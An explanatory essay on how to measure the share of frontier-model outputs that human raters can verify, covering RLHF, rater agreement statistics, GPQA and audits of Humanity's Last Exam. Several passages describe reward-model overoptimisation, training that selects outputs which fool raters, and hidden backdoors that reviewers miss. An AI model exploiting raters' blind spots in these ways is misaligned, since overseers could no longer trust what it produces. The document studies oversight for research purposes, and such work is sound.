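# Measuring how much of what frontier AI models produce human raters can verify

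## What it means for a human to verify a model's output

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shape much of their models' behaviour by having people judge samples of it. These raters may be paid contractors, specialists, or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model correctly only where raters can tell a good output from a bad one. It is difficult to measure how much of what frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) now produce meets that condition, partly because the phrase "a human can verify this" leaves out most of what one would need to know to test it.

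### From a rater's verdict to a model's behaviour

In the basic method, a model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater marks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model, over many rounds, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

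Developers use a reward model because human judgment takes a lot of labor. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) estimated that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took about 20,000 hours of human effort. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) reported roughly 50,000 comparisons for 300,000 episodes of training. So the reward model scored most of what InstructGPT wrote during training by predicting what a rater would have chosen.

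A little algebra shows what happens to a wrong verdict. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the usual fitting rule assumes that

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Suppose answer A contains a subtle error that B lacks, and raters choose A 70% of the time because it reads better. The best-fitting scores then put A above B by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the developer trains the model towards answers like A. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. Random mistakes do less harm. If raters pick the sound answer 60% of the time, it still gets the higher score (by about 0.41), and the developer can mostly make up for the noise by collecting more data. Errors that most raters miss for the same reason do more damage, because the reward model can learn to misjudge answers in the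 same way, including answers that no rater saw.

Training a model against a verifier also, in effect, searches for such errors. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier: its approvals track the truth, consulting it takes far fewer resources than generating a candidate answer, and a model trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. According to the paper, human raters and reward models fail the third condition once optimisation is strong enough. In the paper's simple simulation, a judge picks the candidate it scores highest out of N. If its scores correlate with true quality at ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρ times the gain with a perfect judge, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 gets half the gain (50.2% in the simulation, at N = 4,096). This case is benign because quality still rises with N. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023)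 that the paper cites, the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while the reward it stood in for peaked and then fell.

AI systems now do much of the judging. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that when developers reward aligned behaviour in training, an AI usually evaluates the model's actions against a preference model or a written specification. A person still has to establish that the AI judge is right, and doing so for any particular output requires being able to judge that output.

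### The condition applies to each output

RLHF depends on raters being able to judge each output they see. A model can be much smarter than its raters overall while much of what it writes remains easy for them to check, so the common worry that RLHF stops working once models are smarter than their raters isn't quite right.

Factoring is the clearest example of an answer that is much easier to check than to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed answer takes a split second. A less extreme case would be a model that finds a one-page proof that had eluded every specialist. A competent mathematician might need an afternoon to confirm the proof, and could then reward the model, confident that the proof is correct.

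A weaker model might write a 60-page report on the market for industrial pumps, with 300 citations. The rater could check any single sentence, but checking all of them would take weeks, and the rater has half an hour. OpenAI ran into a mild version of this problem with a model that was not superhuman, noting in 2022 that judging a book summary takes a long time for someone who hasn't read the book. Short outputs can also be hard to verify. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, a model that helps contractors find mistakes in code, showed a short function meant to keep a program inside the folder "/safedir". The function tests whether the file's path starts with those characters, so it also lets through a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2". The code looks fine to a rater who doesn't think of that case.

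Some direct evidence suggests that a model's capability can change separately from how easily people can check its output. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about images, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy on their test set rose from 61% to 77%, but ten participants caught 60% of the false statements they were shown from its image descriptions, compared with 70% for the untrained version. A variant of the training penalised errors more heavily on questions people check badly. That model reached 79% accuracy, and participants caught 77% of its false statements. These numbers are rough because they rest on 100 statements per model, and the model is far less capable than frontier models, but the results fit poorly with the idea that more capable models are necessarily harder to check.

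### Whether judging is easier than producing

The optimistic case has rested on the general claim that evaluation is easier than generation. In 2022, OpenAI planned to have AI systems do alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) and humans review it, arguing that evaluating such research is "substantially easier than producing it".

Leike, one of the plan's three authors, made the fullest argument a few months later. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Companies assess employees with a small fraction of the effort that the job takes. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference: a paper costs its authors perhaps 1,000 hours or more and its reviewers about 12 between them, yet separate committees reach the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of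 the time. (Two committees can agree and both be wrong about the science. Leike himself limits the claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.)

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the standard explanation for why an answer is easier to judge than to produce. Producing one involves searching a vast space of possibilities, and judging one doesn't. Anyone with a reliable judge can produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each, so the extra difficulty of producing comes from the search. Whether one can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question in computer science, and most computer scientists think one can't.

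I̶t is tempting to lean on that conjecture harder than it will bear.

NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore implies that some problems with easy checks are hard to solve, but we can't infer from it how many of the tasks people give AI have easy checks. Some problems are easier to solve than to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

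Leike lists exceptions himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Someone can also design a flaw to escape notice. For instance, an attacker who controls the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it. And if a reviewer must approve code before anyone may run it, rewriting it from scratch could be quicker than finding what is hidden in it. For the hard cases, he says reviewers can reject whatever the model fails to justify. That seems right, but as he acknowledges, they will also reject good work.

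A commenter under the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised what I̶ take to be

 the sharper objection: selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. Leike's spectators and shoppers mostly judge things that nobody has optimised against their particular blind spots, and RLHF does optimise against its raters.

Most direct tests of the claim on frontier work study AI checkers. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark their own step-by-step solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, with human annotators supplying the correct labels. The models consistently marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. This bar is lower than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would mark correctly the same share it had got right.

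Those who made the optimistic case also expected it to stop holding. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI called RLHF's assumption of accurate human evaluation a "fundamental limitation". It thought people were then "pretty good at this" but would get worse as tasks grew harder. In 2024, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming more subtle, and conceded that even an expert with AI help may be unable to judge the answer to an extremely complex task. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that "we can still read and understand their outputs", and that many current methods won't work the same way once this stops being true. He also reported little progress after much of a year's research on hard tasks with fuzzy standards of success. These statements about the limits of human verification come from well-placed people, but none includes a measurement of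 those limits.

### Defining the verifiable fraction

To measure the boundary one has to fix five things.

- **Which outputs.** All the replies a chatbot sends in a week, or only its answers to graduate chemistry questions.
- **Which raters.** Crowd workers, say, or practising surgeons.
- **How much time** they have for each output.
- **Which tools.** Can they run the code, search the web, ask another model? Leike's example of a product that buyers judge badly is the nutritional supplement, where a proper check takes laboratory equipment.
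- **What probability of a right verdict** counts as good enough.

An output is verifiable if a rater from the stated group, with the stated time and tools, has at least the stated probability $q$ of reaching the correct verdict on it. The correct verdict, or ground truth, is established independently of the rater. The verifiable fraction $V$ is the share of the stated outputs with $p(x) \ge q$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that such a rater reaches the correct verdict on output $x$.

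The image study by Pang and colleagues comes close to such a measurement. They recruited 65 volunteers and showed each false statement about an image to five of them, who had 20 seconds to judge it and no tool but the image. They classed an error as "obvious" if at least 80% of its viewers judged it correctly. By their counts, 1,114 of 2,036 errors met that threshold, which makes the verifiable fraction about 55%. That fraction would probably change with different false statements, volunteers, time limits, tools or thresholds.

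The definition assumes that there is a right verdict, but much of what people ask of chatbots has none. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates factual and computational tasks from aesthetic ones and observes that aesthetic outputs resist objective measurement. A rater who prefers the plainer of two poems can't be mistaken in the way that a rater who approves a false proof is. RLHF collects both kinds of judgment through the same interface. Any estimate of the verifiable fraction therefore has to exclude matters of taste, and should be published with the amount excluded.

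Verifiable also differs from verified. An output's verifiability depends on what raters would conclude if they tried to check it, and nobody tries to check most outputs. Raters can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most research on helping humans oversee AI for scoring only whether the judge's final verdict was right, with far less attention to whether the judge found the real error. Its own collection includes arguments that reach the correct verdict on a computer program but misidentify what is wrong with it. Such a verdict gives the correct signal for that program but little reason to trust the same rater on the next one.

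### Why average accuracy is not enough

Most studies report rater accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, averaged over outputs. An accuracy of 80% does not mean that raters can verify 80% of outputs.

If an output counts as verifiable when raters judge it correctly at least 90% of the time, an average accuracy of 80% is compatible with any verifiable fraction from zero to about 89%. The fraction is zero if raters judge every output correctly 80% of the time, because no output reaches 90%. It is 60% if raters always judge 60% of outputs correctly and guess on the other 40%, with a 50% chance of being right (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). It is about 89% if raters are right 90% of the time on that share of outputs and always wrong on the rest.

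If each output gets one rating, the two worlds produce the same data, with four right verdicts for every wrong one. A second, independent rating of each output distinguishes the two worlds. In the first, both raters are right on 64% of outputs, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. In the second, the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. Measuring the verifiable fraction therefore requires several people to rate the same output, and a known correct answer to score their ratings against.

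Two ratings are enough to distinguish these two cases but not to classify any single output. Even five ratings leave a lot of noise. Under the rule in the image study, an error that people detected no better than a coin toss would still count as obvious nearly one time in five (6 chances in 32). A researcher can correct for this noise across a large set of items, but not for individual items, by estimating what spread of underlying probabilities would produce the observed pattern of scores.

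### Adding up over kinds of output

Raters do well on some kinds of work and badly on others. Even within one field, as the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues of alignment research, some types are easier to evaluate than others. The overall figure is a weighted sum:

$$V = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of outputs that are of kind $k$, and $v_k$ is the verifiable fraction within that kind. With invented numbers: if 70% of outputs are everyday answers ($v$ = 0.95), 20% are code ($v$ = 0.6) and 10% are long research reports ($v$ = 0.1), then $V$ is 0.795. It follows that $V$ can move when the mix of tasks changes, even if raters get no better or worse at anything. The sum also counts a one-line reply and a report that took a model six hours as one output each, which may not be how anyone would want to weight them.

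The most important way to divide outputs is into correct and wrong ones. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who approves everything gives the right verdict on every correct output. The verifiable fraction is then 95%, however accurate raters must be for an output to count as verifiable, even though this rater has verified nothing. A rater who rejects everything looks just as good on a test made up only of errors. A useful figure therefore separates how often raters catch wrong outputs (the detection rate) from how often they reject correct ones (the false-alarm rate).

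All of this assumes that the researcher knows which outputs are wrong, which is hardest to establish where raters are weakest. Someone can check a statement about a photograph by looking for longer than 20 seconds. But Recchia and colleagues note that even specialists often find long chains of expert reasoning difficult to check, and that accurate labels for the errors are slow and expensive to produce. For more advanced models, there may be nobody who can identify the errors. Leike discusses a hypothetical model that predicts human biology in great detail but can't explain its predictions. If it proposes a drug, no reviewer can tell from the proposal whether the drug is safe, and a clinical trial would only partly answer the question because it could miss side effects that take many years to appear.

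Kinds of output like that tend to be left out of the sum because no one can estimate their $v_k$. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that raters do as well on them as on everything else. In the invented example, dropping the research reports and rescaling the other weights raises $V$ from just under 80% to 87%, even though the raters' judgments haven't improved.

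## Agreement between raters

Researchers who collect human verdicts on model outputs usually report how often two raters gave the same verdict on the same output. This agreement rate is easy to produce because it takes two verdicts per output and no ground truth. People who build labelled datasets often treat consistent labels as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), trace this habit to the idea that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so raters who agree have probably found the right answer. This argument doesn't apply to yes/no verdicts, because there is only one way to be wrong.

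### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two raters each mark the same outputs as correct or wrong, and give the same verdict on a share $p$ of them. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their mean accuracy on those outputs is one half. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If $s$ is the share of their agreements that are right, then

$$\text{mean accuracy} = ps + \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

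Nobody can know $s$ without ground truth, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, which gives

$$\frac{1-p}{2} \;\le\; \text{mean accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

Two raters who agree on 71% of outputs can have a mean accuracy no higher than 85.5% and no lower than 14.5%. The lower limit falls as agreement rises, so two raters who agree on 99% of outputs could have a mean accuracy anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%.

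Getting a single number takes two assumptions: both raters have the same accuracy $a$, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}.$$

For $p = 0.71$ this gives $a \approx 0.82$. (The equation has a second solution, 0.18, so one must also assume that the raters do better than a coin toss.)

The assumption most likely to fail is that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters who both overlook "/safedir2" in OpenAI's code example will agree that the code is fine. Suppose a fifth of outputs contain an error that every rater misses, and raters make independent mistakes on the rest. If two equally accurate raters agree on 71% of all outputs, their accuracy is 76% on the rest and only 61% overall.

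Uneven difficulty also inflates the estimate. Raters average 80% accuracy in both of the hypothetical worlds described earlier. The formula correctly returns 80% when every output is equally difficult, but it returns 89% when raters guess on 40% of outputs.

Agreement does put a ceiling on the verifiable fraction, though, even when raters share mistakes. Suppose that for each output a researcher picks two raters at random from the stated group and has them work separately. If an output is verifiable at the 90% level, the two will agree on it at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On any other output they will agree at least half the time. So if $V$ is the verifiable fraction,

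$$p \ge 0.82V + 0.5(1-V),$$

and agreement of 71% means that $V$ is at most about 66%. There is no corresponding floor, because an output that fools everyone produces as much agreement as one that everyone judges correctly.

### Correcting for chance

Raters can also agree often simply because most outputs get the same verdict. Two raters who each approve 95% of outputs at random, without reading them, will agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa, a family of statistics that correct for this, compares the observed agreement $p$ with the agreement $c$ that one would expect by chance:

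$$\kappa = \frac{p-c}{1-c}.$$

Cohen's version computes $c$ from how often each rater gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two raters who don't read anything get 0, as they should.

Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs as well as on the raters. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of outputs whatever the mix. If half the outputs are correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are correct, each rater approves 86% of outputs, chance agreement rises to 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25. Kappa can therefore fall as models improve and wrong outputs become rarer, even if the raters remain equally accurate.

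Kappa does not correct for mistakes that raters share. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question and therefore have perfect chance-corrected agreement.

### Inferring accuracy from overlapping ratings

With three or more raters on the same outputs, one can drop the assumption that they are equally good. If raters A and B have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make independent mistakes, their agreement rate satisfies

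$$2p_{AB} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1).$$

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. This gives three equations with three unknowns, the raters' accuracies. If we assume, as before, that each rater is right more than half the time, then A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. Roughly, A must be the most accurate because A agrees with B and C more often than they agree with each other.

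Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records, where several doctors had questioned the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. For yes/no verdicts, the method estimates each rater's detection rate and false-alarm rate. It can start from the majority verdict on each output and calculate how often each rater departs from it. It then uses those error rates to calculate a new probability that each output is correct, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats the calculation until the estimates stabilize.

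The result can differ from the majority verdict. This example adapts a case from Passonneau and Carpenter to verdicts on model outputs. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and three raters have detection rates of 75%, 65% and 90% and false-alarm rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. The first two flag an output as wrong and the third approves it. The probability that an output is wrong and receives these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or about 0.010. The probability that it is correct and receives them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.077. So the output has only an 11% chance of being wrong, even though two of the three raters flagged it.

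They also tried the method on a real task, identifying which sense a word has in a sentence, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. It assigned most sentences a sense with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the crowd's labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the right answer can't be found. But the certainty is the model's estimate, and is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

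*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out those strong assumptions: each rater behaves the same way throughout, a rater's response to an item depends only on its true label, and raters' errors are independent once that label is fixed. This means a rater is as likely to miss a subtle error as a blatant one, which is a poor description of people checking frontier models. When nearly everyone misses the same error, the method treats the shared verdict as true and rates the one rater who noticed it as less accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a dataset in which annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones.

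One can add a difficulty term for each item, but according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), it is unclear whether the data can then determine a unique answer. The methods with the best guarantees for the original model use the joint responses of three raters at a time, and estimating those reliably normally takes a large number of responses, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Collecting that many is practical when each judgment takes seconds.

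### Professionals comparing whole pieces of work

Judgments took much longer in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), averaging over an hour per comparison. *GDPval* collected tasks, such as producing legal documents, financial models and engineering designs, from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, some by AI models and some by a human expert. These graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

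Unlike agreement on a yes/no verdict, that figure counts partial agreement. Graders gave a score of 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is one minus the gap between their scores. A grader who calls a tie therefore half-agrees with one who prefers the model. The share of pairs who gave exactly the same verdict could be anywhere from 42% to 71%. Graders choosing among the three options at random would score 56% on this measure, so the professionals were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

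The 66% ceiling on the verifiable fraction still holds with half marks. It would apply to these comparisons if each had a right answer, but that is doubtful because the graders also weighed style, format and aesthetics. The graders may also have shared biases. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that, despite the blinding, graders could have guessed where some deliverables came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If graders shared a dislike of AI-sounding prose, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

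Raters agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred to it. Two good reports are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one, even if a reader can check every claim in both, so lower agreement about the better models doesn't by itself show that their work is harder to verify.

OpenAI also built an AI grader and compared its 66% agreement with the professionals to their 71% agreement with each other. An AI grader can exceed the human figure, although people often treat it as a ceiling. A perfect grader would agree with a professional whenever the professional was right, which would be 82% of the time for yes/no verdicts with 71% agreement and independent mistakes. An AI grader that matches the human figure could be about as accurate as the humans, or it could have learned the same mistakes.

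### Splitting a judgment into criteria

Agreement can be far higher than this. For *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work involving blueprints, charts, scans and maps, three domain experts graded one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks. They marked each criterion in a rubric as pass or fail rather than comparing whole deliverables. By GDPval's agreement measure, pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time. All three gave the same verdict on 99.7% of criteria, and kappa was 0.996. If their mistakes were independent, each expert made about one mistake per thousand criteria, a remarkably low rate for people checking long lists of details.

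Singh and colleagues attribute the agreement to objective, factual criteria, such as computed values, tolerances and required fields. They also included only criteria worth at least three out of five points, and removed some redundant passing checks from high-scoring tasks. The 99.8% agreement might not hold for minor formatting criteria, but those matter less here.

The more important limitation is that each criterion states what the grader should find. Before grading began, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric, and a second expert reviewed it. When two graders agree that a spreadsheet contains the expected total, they confirm only that it matches the rubric, and they would probably agree just as often if the rubric's total were wrong.

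A rubric counts as a tool under the definition of verifiability, and with it the experts could settle almost every criterion they were given. Splitting the judgment into criteria helps, but much of the help comes from someone having already solved the task. If no person has solved a problem, nobody can write the expected values into its rubric.

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, shows that the splitting achieves little without such values. Its physicians also gave one yes/no verdict at a time, on whether a chatbot's reply met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians who graded the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would agree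 in about 65% of cases. By this rough calculation, kappa is a little under 0.4. Three AI models classified the criteria and labelled most of them normative, meaning that they concern whether the reply did what a good reply should. Criteria with more normative wording had slightly more disagreement.

Raters can also disagree about what belongs in the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three people with experience of grading business-school cases each write their own rubric for the same ten questions and then grade the same AI answers. Although all three had the instructor's model solution, only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Ten answers is a tiny sample, but the contrast with MKA suggests that much of the disagreement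 is about what should count, which a shared rubric hides by settling it in advance.

Another gap in rubrics, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge, is that graders check whether an answer meets the listed criteria but don't audit it for false or unsupported claims outside them. A report could satisfy every criterion and still contain an invented statistic. This matters a great deal for RLHF because training against a rubric doesn't discourage errors outside the criteria.

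### Experts and non-experts

GDPval, MKA and HealthBench all relied on specialists, so a developer can't learn from them whether cheaper raters would have reached the same verdicts on the same outputs. Experts are much better than outsiders at answering hard questions in their field, but that doesn't show how much better they are at judging an existing answer.

Two older projects collected preferences from experts and the public. For MT-Bench, people with relevant expertise compared models' replies in a set of test conversations, while Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the 2023 paper on both projects for its finding that AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result did a lot to make AI judges respectable, but it concerned the chatbots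 of 2023 and was based on which reply people preferred, with no independent check on whether that reply was correct.

A better comparison would have experts and non-experts rate the same outputs, and report agreement within each group and between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts agree with each other 80% of the time and with crowd workers 70% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the formula for pairs of raters gives an accuracy of 89% for experts and 76% for crowd workers, and predicts that crowd workers will agree with each other 63% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, they probably share mistakes, or tastes, that the experts don't, and their high agreement would be a reason to trust them less.

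Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, and they say this method could have missed a real effect. Removing the votes of the seven most inconsistent graders changed the rate of split verdicts by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement didn't come from a few unusual physicians.

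### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about taste

Disagreement about matters of taste doesn't count against an output's verifiability the way disagreement about a tax calculation does, because matters of taste have no right verdict. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that comes from human or methodological error, which researchers should reduce as noise, from disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience, which they should record as signal.

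Much of the disagreement in preference data seems to be about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) identified causes from 100 randomly chosen disagreements in each of two datasets. Raters differed over the layout of replies, over requests where the choice comes down to personal taste, and over whether and how the model should refuse. GDPval combines taste and accuracy in a single ranking. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on aesthetics such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two graders could agree on every fact about a pair of deliverables and still rank them differently because one cares more about layout.

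Developers can remove such disagreements from a dataset without resolving them. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the public release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement. This is a sensible way to get cleaner training data, but it discards both samples where raters differed in taste and samples they couldn't judge. An agreement rate calculated on the remaining samples would therefore overstate how well raters can judge the full set.

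*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement between raters by whether they lie in the material, the task or the rater, and notes that they interact. A badly worded question can lead two careful people to answer different questions. HealthBench provides some evidence that this matters. For a subset of cases, a separate panel of physicians had labelled the source of any uncertainty in the patient's question. The odds of disagreement between raters were 2.55 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty. When medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the odds were essentially unchanged (1.01 times as high). Perhaps physicians can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear, but make different assumptions about missing details of the patient's situation.

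If that is right, giving raters more information could let them verify some outputs they currently can't. The gain might be small, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also didn't test whether supplying it helps. A direct test would have raters judge the same outputs again with more context, time or tools, and rate accuracy and presentation separately. The extra help should mainly reduce disagreements about facts rather than taste.

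Such a test would need many more verdicts per output than researchers usually collect. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated different ways of spending a rating budget, using data on subjective judgments such as whether a comment is toxic. Rating more items worked better than adding raters when the aim was to match the majority verdict. When the aim was to capture the range of opinion on each item, the usual one to five raters were often too few, and reliable results often took more than ten. Measuring the verifiable fraction is closer to the second aim because it depends on how much verdicts vary on each output. Each GDPval comparison takes more than an hour, so collecting ten verdicts on one model's work for each of the 220 tasks would take over 2,200 hours of professional time.

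## Expert-written questions that web search cannot answer

When raters share a mistake, researchers can detect it by testing them on questions with known answers, but not by measuring how often they agree. Specialists usually write the hard questions. The best-known set is GPQA, several hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They called the questions "Google-proof" because skilled people mostly failed to answer them even with unrestricted web access.

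### How people and models score on GPQA

A specialist wrote each question, with four answer options and an explanation of the correct one. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, and the writer could revise it before a third specialist tried. Three experts in other fields also tried to answer it. They could use the web freely and were offered bonuses for correct answers. The whole process took roughly two hours of paid expert time per question.

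The specialists picked the writer's answer 65% of the time. People from other fields picked it 34% of the time, after spending an average of more than half an hour on each question. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time. If we assume that people either know an answer or guess evenly among the four options, the specialists knew the answers to 53% of the questions, and people from other fields knew 12% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34).

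The specialists' score is hard to interpret because the question's writer may have been wrong. GPQA reports that in a quarter of the disagreements, the specialist described having made a mistake. Counting those cases in the writer's favour raises agreement to 74%. The other 26% is some mixture of wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and mistakes that the specialist never noticed.

AI developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions for which both specialists chose the writer's answer, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran leading models of 2025 on this subset. GPT-5 scored 84.5% and Grok 4 scored 87%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the specialists' 65%, which covers every question the creators collected, including the ones that the Diamond filter removed. Even if models now answer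 such questions better than specialists do, specialists may still be able to check the models' answers.

### Answering a question and verifying an answer

A rater in RLHF judges a proposed answer, which nobody in the GPQA study had to do. Suppose first that the model gives no reasoning, so the rater works out an answer alone and approves the model's if the two match. An outsider who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest would approve 34% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones (0.88 × 0.25). The outsider therefore rejects 78% of wrong answers but also 66% of right ones, catching most wrong answers only by rejecting most answers. The 12-percentage-point gap between these rejection rates equals the share of questions the outsider knew. If the model is right 85% of the time, the outsider's verdicts are right 41% of the time, whereas approving every answer unread would be right 85% of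 the time.

Specialists who judge by re-answering also run into trouble. By the same arithmetic, they catch 88% of wrong answers and reject 35% of right ones. With a model that is right 85% of the time, the model is right in more than two-thirds of the cases where the specialist's answer differs from it. (This assumes independent mistakes and correct keys. It also assumes that the model would do as well on the full set as on Diamond, which is probably too generous to the model.)

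Re-answering a question is often a poor way to check an answer, though, because a proposed answer gives the rater something to test. One GPQA question asks for the matrices that describe a certain kind of noise in a quantum system. Deriving them takes some calculation, but any valid set must satisfy a simple identity, so a solver can eliminate the options that fail it. A specialist who made a careless mistake on this question said afterwards that elimination would have worked. The reasoning given with an answer can help outsiders in the same way, since they may be able to look up a cited source, rerun a calculation or notice that two steps contradict each other.

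A model's explanations can also mislead raters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders who read them approve 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Their verdicts on the model that answers 85% of questions correctly are now right about 80% of the time, up from 41%. But the gap between their approval rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 12 points to 10, so they have become slightly worse at telling the two apart. RLHF makes this a real risk because it trains models to produce answers that raters approve.

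We can't tell from GPQA scores which effect is larger. GPQA's questions are also unusual, because their writers were trying to produce questions that outsiders would fail. A low score for outsiders therefore partly reflects the writers' success. Most requests to a chatbot are nothing like this, so GPQA-style questions would get a small weight in any sum over kinds of output. GPQA is easier than ordinary use in one respect, because its participants were given four options, one of which was supposed to be right.

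### Auditing the answers to Humanity's Last Exam

The answer keys provide more direct evidence about verification. A specialist judged each answer correct, and in most of these projects other specialists looked at it before publication. An auditor who later shows that an answer is wrong has found an error that these specialists missed.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which researchers have audited more than most benchmarks, has 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote them, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a detailed rationale. Several frontier models then tried it, and the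 organisers considered only questions that the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees reviewed each question one to three times, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, preprint) concentrated on whether questions followed the guidelines, and did not have to spend more than five minutes verifying a rationale. Many of the questions would take a specialist far longer than that to solve.

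In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity’s Last Exam. According to its summary, quoted in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions had answers that directly conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its literature agent and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

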